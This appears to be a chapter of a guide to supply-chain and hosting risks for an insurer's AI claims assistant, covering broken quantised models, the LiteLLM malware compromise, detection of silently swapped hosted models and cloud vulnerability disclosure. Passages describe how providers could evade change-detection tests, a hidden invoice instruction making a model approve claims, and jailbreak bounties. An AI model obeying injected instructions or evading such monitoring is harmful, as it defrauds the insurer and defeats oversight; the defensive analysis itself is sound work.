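where $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller matrices that make up the adapter. Training chose them to suit one particular $W$. If the insurer applies the adapter to a later release of the base model with matrices of the same size, the addition still works, but nobody has trained or tested the resulting model.

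A search index depends on its embedding model in a similar way. Suppose the claims assistant looks up policy clauses before drafting a letter. An embedding model converts each clause into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the index stores these vectors. The assistant also converts the customer's question into a vector and retrieves the clauses whose vectors are nearest. A different embedding model would produce different vectors for the same text. If the insurer changes the model without rebuilding the index, and the new vectors are the same length as the old ones, the search will still return clauses, but they may have little to do with the question.

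Prompt format is a third example. Chat models are trained on conversations laid out with particular markers, so the software running a model has to use the same layout, which it normally takes from a template stored with the model. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 coding-capable model files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, and 22 popular files that other people had published on Hugging Face. Two of the Hugging Face files had no template, so the software used a generic one, and they solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks. With the template meant for that model, they solved 98 and 101. A tester who did not know the template was missing would have badly underestimated the model.

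Another entry, which affects how the software splits text into tokens (the short pieces that a model reads), was missing from 26 of the 305 official files. These included all 12 versions of one small coding model, for which 6% to 8% of the prompt tokens came out differently. Those versions performed poorly even at full precision, but the other 14 files without the entry worked, so Patodiya did not conclude that the missing entry caused the poor performance.

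### Quantised files that load but do not work

Seven of the 305 official files barely worked, even though higher-precision versions of the same models worked. Six solved none of the 164 tasks and the seventh solved six. All seven were models with no more than 4 billion parameters, quantised to roughly 2 or 3 bits per weight. They did not crash or slow down. When asked for a one-line function, one produced a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it does, but no working code.

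Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights. In each case all the weights matched the published file, so nobody had corrupted or altered it. A standard conversion had broken these models. A hash check would have confirmed that the insurer had the correct file, but it would not have detected the fault.

The conversion had left out an optional calibration step, which runs sample text through the model to measure which weights matter most, so the converter can round them more carefully. For one coding model, adding calibration raised the scores of three of the four failing versions from zero to between 76 and 113 out of 164 tasks. But a smaller model from the same family still worked after the same uncalibrated conversion, so the conversion method alone is not enough to predict which files will fail.

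The library's pages gave neither the recipe nor any test results, which made the fault hard to diagnose. In the first version of the study, Patodiya compared the broken files with another distributor's calibrated ones and wrongly reported that the official files were defective conversions. Rebuilding them with the same recipe corrected the mistake. The library was still serving the five files unchanged in October 2026, two months after the first tests.

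Patodiya's 15-task screening test can detect non-functional model files in about 30 seconds each, and none of 66 files that passed it turned out to be non-functional on further testing. However, the test can miss partial damage. A 2-bit version of the smaller coding model passed with 13 out of 15 but solved only 10 of 49 other tasks, whereas a 4-bit version solved 28. The insurer also quantised its claims model, so it should compare the quantised and original versions on a large set of its own invoices. The study's 2.3% failure rate may not apply to invoice processing, because the study tested only programming.

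### The LiteLLM compromise

Matching works best for flaws that have been public for a while, but in March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM that did their damage within hours.

Attackers compromised Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their automated build process. This exposed a credential for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both contained code to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. In 1.82.7 this code ran only when a program used LiteLLM's proxy server, but in 1.82.8 it ran every time Python started, including during installation.

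The attackers uploaded both versions directly to PyPI, and neither existed in the GitHub repository, so reading the project's source code would not have revealed the attack.

The company FutureSearch discovered the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 by accident. According to its report *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a code editor plugin had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A bug made the malware keep launching copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Users tried to share information in a public GitHub thread, but hundreds of bots flooded it with spam and someone closed it from the owner's account.

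Accounts of the scale differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the time at about 40 minutes. A user deciding whether to investigate would sensibly use the longest window. LiteLLM told people to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00.

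Exposure depended largely on how strictly a project specified its dependencies. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. A lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, protected a project unless someone regenerated it during the attack. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it used fixed versions. But a library's lock file protects only the library's developers. Anyone else who newly installs the library gets whatever versions its published requirements allow.

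A user who wanted to know whether they were affected could work through several checks.

1. Find the installed version of LiteLLM on every machine, including machines where nobody had deliberately installed it.
2. Search the logs of automated builds from that day. A temporary build machine could have installed the package, leaked its credentials and then disappeared. LiteLLM shared scripts for this search.
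3. Check any container image built during the window.
4. Look for `litellm_init.pth`, the file that launched the malware in 1.82.8, and for network traffic to the two domains that received the stolen data.
5. If any of these checks finds something, replace every password and key that the machine held.

Several of these checks require records from the day of the attack. If the insurer's server had installed 1.82.8 in the morning and a clean version that evening, an inventory taken the next day would have shown no match with the public record, even though the credentials had already been stolen. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, confirmed a security incident connected to the attack, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*.

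LiteLLM compared earlier releases with the source code on GitHub and published hashes for those that matched. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that an outside firm also reviewed the last 20 versions and found no sign of compromise.

PyPI recommends lock files, along with a "cooldown" that stops the installer from using packages published in, for example, the last three days. Three days would have been long enough in this case. But old versions have flaws too, as Liu and colleagues' figures for exact requirements show, so PyPI advises combining a cooldown with a scanner that lets urgent security fixes through. The hash in the lock file matters as well as the version number, because attackers with a stolen credential could once add a poisoned file to an old release. To prevent this, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old in July 2026, according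 to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026).

### AI audits of open code

Software with public source code has become much easier to audit. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other widely used server software, says that people without expertise can now find real vulnerabilities by giving a commercial AI model the source code and a few simple prompts. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) reports that most AI-generated reports were worthless at first, but that their quality improved markedly a few months into 2026. Maintainers now often receive the same finding from several people at once. These duplicates create a lot of work and suggest that an attacker with the same tools could find the same flaws.

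According to CNCF, many organisations, including Anthropic and Google, have reported finding flaws by having AI models read source code. Anthropic has also described how a model can combine several flaws into one attack and defeat standard security controls.

Discoveries like these make a good inventory more valuable. CNCF expects a large volume of patches and says that organisations must be able to tell quickly and cheaply whether they use a library that has just been fixed. The insurer can check its own serving software if it has kept the inventory up to date, but it cannot tell whether the provider of the hosted model runs the same library.

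Outsiders also cannot audit the provider's private code in this way. A closed component may have few published flaws only because few people could look for them. Attackers also have a harder time without the source code, but an insider or a thief who obtained it could search it with the same AI tools. The provider can run these audits itself, and some probably do. The insurer should ask whether its provider does, how often, and how soon it installs fixes for the open-source libraries it uses.

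## Hosted models that change or are swapped without notice

The provider's answers describe its system only on the day it gives them. The insurer chooses a hosted model by name, but the provider decides what runs under that name and can change it without the insurer finding out.

### What can change behind a fixed name

The weights are only one of the things that determine a reply.

| What changes | How it can happen | Earlier results that may no longer hold |
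|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further or points the name at another model | All of them, including any search for backdoors |
| Precision | The provider quantises the model to save money | Accuracy, especially on difficult inputs; refusals |
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation) | An employee edits it | Resistance to jailbreaks and injected instructions |
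| Filters | The provider tightens or loosens them | Attack success rates; wrongly blocked requests |
| Routing | Some requests go to a cheaper model or to servers with other settings | Any average, because the mixture behind it has changed |
| Hardware and serving software | The provider adds new chips or updates a compiler | Exact repeatability; any certificate for the old system |
| Limits on input length or reasoning | The provider lowers them to save computing power | Results on long documents and hard problems |

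A change to a hosted model can invalidate earlier test results even if it doesn't make the model worse. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate only for the model tested. A replacement could perform better on average and still follow a hidden instruction that the old model ignored.

Changes to hosted models can be deliberate or accidental. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) note that a provider might, for example, serve a quantised or harmfully fine-tuned model under the original name, or add a system prompt that makes jailbreaks easier. Some providers may not realise they are doing so. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt in three incidents in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

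Even an open-weight model with a precise name can vary from one provider to the next. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports differences in speed, error handling and the amount of text a model would accept. A claim file that one provider accepts may be too long for another.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks. In one, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

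The first version of the study tested only primes, and critics objected that this cannot measure skill. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, without either checking any number. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the figures above come from this revised test.

The objection was a good one, at least for the June version of GPT-4. That version called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper gives 99.7%, apparently an addition error), so it got nearly all the composites right but only about 2.4% of the primes. A test with primes alone would therefore have shown a very large drop in accuracy. On the balanced test, it did about as well as random guessing.

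The March score of 84% holds up, because a model that always gave the same answer would score only 50% when half the numbers are prime. GPT-4 did become worse at this task with this prompt, but the cause seems to be that it followed instructions differently. In June it no longer thought step by step when told to, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. A second arithmetic task showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 83.6% to 35.2%. The study is therefore better evidence that a prompt stopped working than that GPT-4 lost mathematical ability.

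That difference may not matter much to a customer. If the insurer's prompt tells the model to compare the invoice with the policy before drafting a letter, and an update makes the model skip that step, the letters get worse either way.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate, dated snapshots that anyone could choose between, so the study does not show that a model changed secretly. A customer who pins a dated version avoids this kind of drift until the provider retires that version, as long as the provider does not change what it serves under that date.

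### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, Claude's replies got worse for some users because of faults in the systems that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in unusual detail.

The largest fault, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming version that could take much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

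The other two faults began with updates on 25 and 26 August to software for Google's TPUs, one of three kinds of chip on which Claude runs. One fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai greeting. The other came from a compiler bug affecting a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable next tokens. The method sometimes dropped the most probable token. This happened only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

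Anthropic had complete access to its own system and still took weeks to work out what was wrong. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

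An outside tester would have had even less chance of detecting the fault. When 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, 100 independent test requests had a 45% chance of all missing the faulty servers. But the requests were not independent, because routing was "sticky". Once a user had reached a faulty server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. The insurer's tests could therefore have gone almost entirely to good servers while another customer's work went to faulty ones.

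Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and nothing in the postmortem contradicts this. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its live systems. But it says it does not normally share this much technical detail, so customers may not get a postmortem for every fault.

### Testing whether two models are the same

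The insurer could rerun its whole test set every week, but this is expensive, and a test set shows only whether answers are right or wrong, so a model can change a lot before its score changes. Simply comparing replies doesn't work either, since models usually choose words partly at random and the same model will answer the same prompt in many ways.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, a standard method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The tester collects replies from a trusted reference and from the endpoint, using the same prompts and settings, then tests the hypothesis that both have the same probability of producing any given reply.

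To compare the sets, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character or token. Call this similarity $k$. If $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the reference, and $z$ and $z'$ are replies from the endpoint, the distance between the two sources is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

If both sources are the same, replies are as similar across the two sets as within them, and $D$ is zero. If replies share 12 positions on average within the reference set, 14 within the endpoint's set and only 10 across the sets, $D$ is $12 + 14 - 20 = 6$. Some distance will appear by chance, which the tester can estimate by pooling all the replies, splitting them at random many times and recalculating $D$ for each split. If the original $D$ is larger than 99% of the values from the random splits, that is good evidence of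 a difference between the sources.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the way a model continued passages of Wikipedia, which suggests that training in one area can change a model's output in others.

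Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta has published, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version, and 11 did. At the 1% significance level they used, fewer than one would be expected to be flagged by chance.

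All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Four of the five companies with failing endpoints had disclosed no alteration that would affect the output. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and says the researchers shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

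An endpoint that the test flags may be no worse than the reference. On a set of programming exercises, differences in accuracy rose only moderately with distance. If the model is closed, the insurer has no weights to serve as the reference. It can instead use replies that it saved from the same endpoint last month, which would reveal a change since then but not whether the provider was serving the advertised model when it saved them.

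### Shadow APIs

Whether customers get the advertised model is a most pressing question when they buy access through a reseller instead of the developer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which are services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, without documenting how they get that access.

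They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed venues. They then tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They checked each endpoint with a fingerprinting tool, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. For another three, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

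On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three services. All three endpoints passed the fingerprint check, which suggests that the services had not sold a weaker model under Gemini's name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the services run the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. The three scores are also strikingly close for services with separate operators, which could point to a shared supplier or to something about the way the tests ran.

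This is why the paper separates three claims:

- Divergence means that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one. Lower accuracy, odd response times or a failed equality test can establish this, but none of them identifies the cause.
- Evidence of substitution requires a fingerprint that matches some other, specific model. This supports the claim that the service swapped the model without proving it, because fingerprinting is a matter of probability.
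- A "deceptive model claim" is a service selling one model's name while its answers match another's. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that even this does not establish what the operator intended.

The fingerprint results call for some caution. In a trial with six endpoints whose true models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a swap 5% of the time. These error rates are low, but some of the 11 mismatches are strange. One service's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, and few resellers would cheat by supplying a more expensive model. At two services GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its score on a hard mathematics test fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved only 3.33% of that test. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the service used different models for different requests.

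Safety results were also unreliable. Under one jailbreak, Gemini-2.5-flash got a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API but about 0.67 through the services, so a researcher using the services would have underestimated the risk. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one service and 0.02 through the official API, a twofold difference, though both scores were very low. Price had no measurable relation to how much accuracy an endpoint lost.

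An insurer with a direct contract is not itself buying from such a service, but its contractors might be, and so might researchers whose study it relies on when choosing a model. The audit covered only three of the 17 services, over four months in 2025, and four of the 17 have since closed.

### Detecting small changes from ties

A customer who monitors a model continuously needs a cheaper method than collecting hundreds of long replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which uses only the first token of each reply.

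The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The model scores every possible token. At a temperature of 1, tokens with lower scores still have a fair chance of being picked, but near zero the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. A "border input" is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score, so the model's choice varies between them even at the lowest temperature.

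1. Send many very short random prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each and record how often each token appears.
3. Later, send the same five prompts three times each.
4. Compare the new tokens with the recorded ones. If a prompt that used to give two different tokens now gives only one, the model has probably changed.

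The mathematics of temperature explains why ties are so sensitive. If two tokens have scores that differ by a gap $g$, and the temperature is $T$, the model picks the higher one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

With a tie, $g$ is 0 and $p$ is 50%. Suppose a slight change to the weights raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, $p$ becomes 51.2%, and it would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, $p$ becomes 99.3%, and a few samples are enough. An ordinary prompt is useless at this temperature, because if its best token leads by 2, the same change leaves a gap of at least 1.95 and the model gives the same token as before. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for nearly any small change if there is a tie, and falls to zero if there isn't.

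Computers round scores, which could otherwise take any value and would almost never tie exactly. A busy server also groups requests differently from one moment to the next, which shifts the scores very slightly. As a result, either of two nearly tied scores can come out higher.

### Why one prompt is not enough

Suppose a model has not changed, and a border input has two tied tokens, A and B, each with a probability of one half. The 50 recorded samples will almost certainly include both. A strict test reports a change whenever a token that appears in one set of samples is missing from the other. With three new samples, this happens if all three are A or all three are B:

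$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The strict test therefore raises a false alarm 25% of the time. Running it on five prompts and reporting a change if any one fails would increase the chance of a false alarm to $1-(3/4)^5$, or 76%.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead measure the distance between the new and recorded samples for each prompt, then average the five distances. Each distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies. If the recorded samples are half A and half B, three new samples that are all A give a distance of 0.5, and two As and a B give 1/6.

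When a real change breaks all five ties, each prompt gives a distance of at least 0.5, and so does the average. An unchanged model reaches an average of 0.5 only if every prompt gives three identical tokens, which has a probability of $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.43 also catches changes that break only four of the ties, but it raises the false-alarm rate to about 1.6%. These figures assume exact ties and independent samples, so the real rates will differ somewhat.

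Even at a rate of 0.1%, a test that runs every hour produces eight or nine false alarms a year. When the researchers monitored real endpoints, they therefore counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

They began with 93 inexpensive endpoints, found border inputs on 53, and checked those 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight changed. One of these changes is independently confirmed, because the provider, Together AI, had announced in its changelog that it would redirect requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who missed the notice would have kept requesting the old model by name and received replies from one they had never tested.

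Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, and finding the border inputs cost less than a cent. The endpoints were among the cheapest on the market, so the share that changed may differ for expensive models. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found at least one border input on 78%. The method failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token.

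### Tracking log-probabilities

A tester does not need to look for ties if the API gives grey-box access to the logarithms of next-token probabilities (log-probabilities). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates.

These log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that near-ties can come out both ways. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over many requests, once in an earlier period and once in a later one, and takes the average difference. It then uses random reshuffling, as in model equality testing, to check whether a difference that large could be due to chance. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it had trouble with a form of fine-tuning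 that changes the weights much less.

| | Model equality testing | B3IT | Log-probability tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | Replies, and a trusted reference or earlier replies | The first token, at the lowest temperature | Log-probabilities for the first token |
| Requests per hour of monitoring | 25 | 15 | 1 |
| Yearly cost at GPT-4.1's prices | $146 | $2.20 | $0.14 |
| Result on real endpoints | 11 of 31 differed from the published weights | 8 of 53 changed in 23 days | 37 suspected changes among 189 endpoints in over four months |

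The costs are not fully comparable. Log-probability tracking is cheap partly because it samples once an hour and compares each set of 24 samples with the next, so a change may take most of a day to show up clearly. Its main drawback is that most endpoints do not support it. Only 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned log-probabilities. B3IT was designed to achieve similar sensitivity without log-probabilities, and it comes close.

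Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The provider chooses the precision, software and hardware for these models, so an endpoint can change even though the published weights do not. The researchers saw no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

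### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider can also send most requests to the advertised model and a fraction to a cheaper one. If $P$ is the distribution of replies from the real model, $R$ is that of the substitute, and $\epsilon$ is the share of requests that go to the substitute, the customer sees

$$Q = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R.$$

If a substitute model answers a share $\epsilon = 0.05$ of requests, 19 replies in 20 are genuine and contain no evidence of the substitution. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) calculate how many requests a tester needs to detect it. Their method is to ask for random numbers, because models are biased when they generate them and each model's bias is different. If the substitute often gives replies that the real model almost never would, the number of requests needed is proportional to $1/\epsilon$, so it doubles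 when $\epsilon$ is halved. If the two models' replies overlap heavily, the number grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ and halving $\epsilon$ quadruples it.

For typical pairs of commercial models, it took about 8 requests to detect that a provider was answering 40% of requests with a different model, and about 64 when the share was 5%. A stricter version of the test, with a fixed limit on false alarms and 80 requests, detected a 30% share 85% of the time. However, this leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs, mostly closely related models, whose replies were too similar to tell apart. A provider that wanted to save money without being noticed would probably substitute a closely related model.

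The researchers simulated this mixing from real replies, so their results do not show how common it is. They also compared providers offering the same open-weight model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart.

### What an alarm means

If nearly every pair of providers differs measurably, a measurable difference is a poor reason to suspect fraud. A new graphics card, a compiler update or a backdoor can cause one. In one of the 37 cases from log-probability tracking, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to how the software splits up text.

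The alarm doesn't measure safety either. To learn whether the model has become easier to attack, the insurer has to attack it again, which takes far more requests than detecting the change did. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the attack success rate had doubled from 5% to 10%, it would need about 435 attempts before the change and 435 after. Testing for changes is still worthwhile because it shows when to pay for the attack test. But the insurer must have run the first 435 attempts and kept the results before anything changed.

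The service may also have changed even when B3IT or log-probability tracking detects nothing. A filter that only looks for harmful requests would let the letter "x" through untouched, so the provider could remove the filter without affecting either method's results. Changes that shorten replies can likewise leave the first token unchanged. Yet filters and reply length may matter a great deal in the insurer's tests.

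Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider could hide a change by learning to recognise unusual test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. A stream of one-letter prompts is easy to spot. The provider could also store old answers and repeat them. Providers can also block such tests unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring a maximum reply length of at least 16 tokens for some models that customers reached through OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there. Fingerprints can be faked too, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite recent work in which fine-tuning enabled a weaker model to pass as a stronger one.

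To make tests harder to recognise, Zhu and colleagues use ordinary questions from real users and send each one only once. They run a trusted copy of the model themselves, generate many replies to the same question, and rank the endpoint's reply among them by how predictable its words are. If the models are the same, the endpoint's reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so too many replies near one end indicates a difference. In their experiments, this worked better than model equality testing when the provider mixed genuine and substituted replies, but it requires the model's weights, so the insurer cannot use it on a closed model.

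Other checks need the provider's help. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a hidden watermark in the short summaries of reasoning that some models show to users. An auditor prepares a small add-on for each model that makes it favour certain words known only to the auditor. The auditor can then count those words in a summary to judge whether the right model probably wrote it. But if the provider generates summaries and answers separately, a genuine summary could accompany an answer from a cheaper model. Hardware that signs a statement of which model it is running could give stronger evidence, but only if the provider installs it.

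For now, the insurer can pin a dated version, buy directly from the developer or a documented reseller, and run one of the cheap detectors every day. It should include some ordinary claims in these checks, because they are harder to recognise as tests and closer to what it cares about. When a detector flags a change, the insurer can rerun its invoice and attack tests and ask the provider what happened, though the provider may decline to answer, as Lambda and Nebius did.

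## Security flaws inside cloud services

Cloud providers also used to say nothing about security flaws they had found and fixed unless customers had to do something, as Microsoft acknowledged in *Toward greater transparency* (2024). Such a flaw could let a stranger read the insurer's claims without any change to the model, so the tests for silent changes would not detect it.

### Who looks after which part

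Cloud contracts divide security work between provider and customer, which is called shared responsibility. The provider looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that isolates customers from one another. The customer looks after its own accounts and decides what data to send. Who handles the rest depends on the service. If the insurer rents a bare virtual machine and runs its claims model there, it has to patch the operating system and the serving library itself. If it rents a hosted model, the provider patches both, and the insurer is responsible only for its access keys, the claims it uploads and how it uses the replies.

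Computers use certificates to verify each other's identity. In October 2026, Google blocked eight certificates in the environments it manages after someone compromised their keys. But customers who had built their own container images had to update those themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins*.

The insurer has no way to check the provider's half. A dependency scanner needs a list of installed packages, but the insurer sees only a web address for a hosted model. It often doesn't even know which components the service uses. In August 2026, for example, a critical flaw came to light in a Google service that copies data between systems. The flaw was in a driver from another company, CData, according to vuln.today's *Google Cloud* page, an automatically written list of flaws. A customer that searched its own inventory for CData's software would have found nothing. EU data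 protection law entitles business customers to know which subcontractors handle personal data, but a list of subcontractors doesn't identify the software.

### Why cloud flaws had no numbers

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme numbers publicly known flaws so that scanners, advisories and news reports can all refer to the same flaw by the same number. Member organisations, called numbering authorities, assign the numbers. There were 502 of these authorities by the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

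For a long time, CVE numbers were mainly used to tell people to install an update, but only the provider can update a cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022), a rule added in 2019 allowed CVE numbers for cloud flaws, but only if customers or other companies had to act. Even a serious flaw did not qualify if the provider could fix it alone.

By June 2024 the programme had new rules, which recommend but do not require that a numbering authority publish a flaw that could do significant harm, even if nobody else has to act. Microsoft announced that month that it would number every critical flaw in its cloud services, and Google Cloud followed in November, as Kovacs reported in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Amazon's cloud division also numbers flaws in its services. Microsoft and Google tag these records `exclusively-hosted-service`,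 which means that the customer has nothing to install.

Vulnerability records now include some AI services from the big cloud providers. In 2026, vuln.today listed critical flaws in Dialogflow CX, Google's tool for building chatbots, and in Vertex AI Search for Commerce, which could have let one customer read and alter another's product data.

Companies that develop models are less consistent. OpenAI (2025) generally numbers flaws in software that it distributes, but not flaws on its own servers. Its policy also excludes flaws it finds through its standard internal security work. Anthropic became a numbering authority in July 2026 and is allowed to number flaws in its services, according to Callahan, a writer for the news site Forkast. This permission does not commit Anthropic to doing so.

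The insurer's chance of hearing about a flaw therefore depends on where it rents the model. If it rents an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft has promised a record of any critical flaw in its part of the service, but the insurer should not expect one if it rents the same model directly from OpenAI.

### What a customer loses without a record

A fix protects the insurer from that day on, but someone may already have read its claims. Security Point Break (2026) discussed eight critical cloud flaws to which Microsoft assigned identifiers in May 2026, none of which attackers were known to have exploited. It concluded that Microsoft had patched the problem but customers were still responsible for any exposure.

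To check its logs, the insurer needs to know which service had the flaw, what misuse would look like, and when the flaw began and ended. Without a public record, it may have none of this information, and it can't ask the provider about a flaw it doesn't know about. The security company Wiz has tried to provide such a record with a database of cloud flaws, which held nearly 200 by late 2024.

A cloud provider can also publish a record too late. Six Google Cloud bulletins from September and October 2026 list both the fix date and the publication date. Five concern Application Integration, a service that connects business software.

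| Service | Severity | Fixed | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application Integration | Critical | 17 June | 28 September | 103 |
| Application Integration | Critical | 28 June | 28 September | 92 |
| Application Integration | High | 30 June | 28 September | 90 |
| Application Integration | High | 27 August | 14 October | 48 |
| Compute Engine | High | 31 August | 26 October | 56 |
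| Application Integration | Critical | 11 September | 28 October | 47 |

In two of the six cases, a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had no logs from before the fix by the time the bulletin came out. Vendors usually delay disclosure to give customers time to patch, but Google had already patched the service for everyone. It may have spent the time looking for related flaws, but it gave no reason in the bulletins.

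None of the six bulletins gives a start date either, though some records do. In July 2026 Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed a flaw that could let one customer take over another's repositories in Colab Enterprise, a hosted workspace for data science. The vuln.today record gives the affected period as October 2025 to 10 May 2026, so a customer would know which months to check.

An ordinary scanner is little help with such records because it compares version numbers of installed software, and the insurer has installed nothing. The insurer would have to list its cloud services by name in its inventory and check the bulletins for them.

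### Permission to test

Anyone looking for unpublished flaws in a provider's servers needs the provider's permission, since probing the servers without it can break the terms of service and computer misuse law. Many providers give permission through bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Google Cloud's program pays up to $100,000.

Outside researchers sometimes find flaws that the provider has missed. In May 2024, Microsoft fixed several flaws that Wiz and other researchers had discovered in Azure Machine Learning, its platform for building and running models (Microsoft, 2024).

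Traditional bounties cover servers and code, but not model behaviour. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar problems from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through other channels. If a hidden line in an invoice causes the hosted model to approve a claim, the flaw could cost the insurer money but will probably never get a CVE number. A few bounties cover model behaviour, usually narrowly. In 2024, for example, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden topics.

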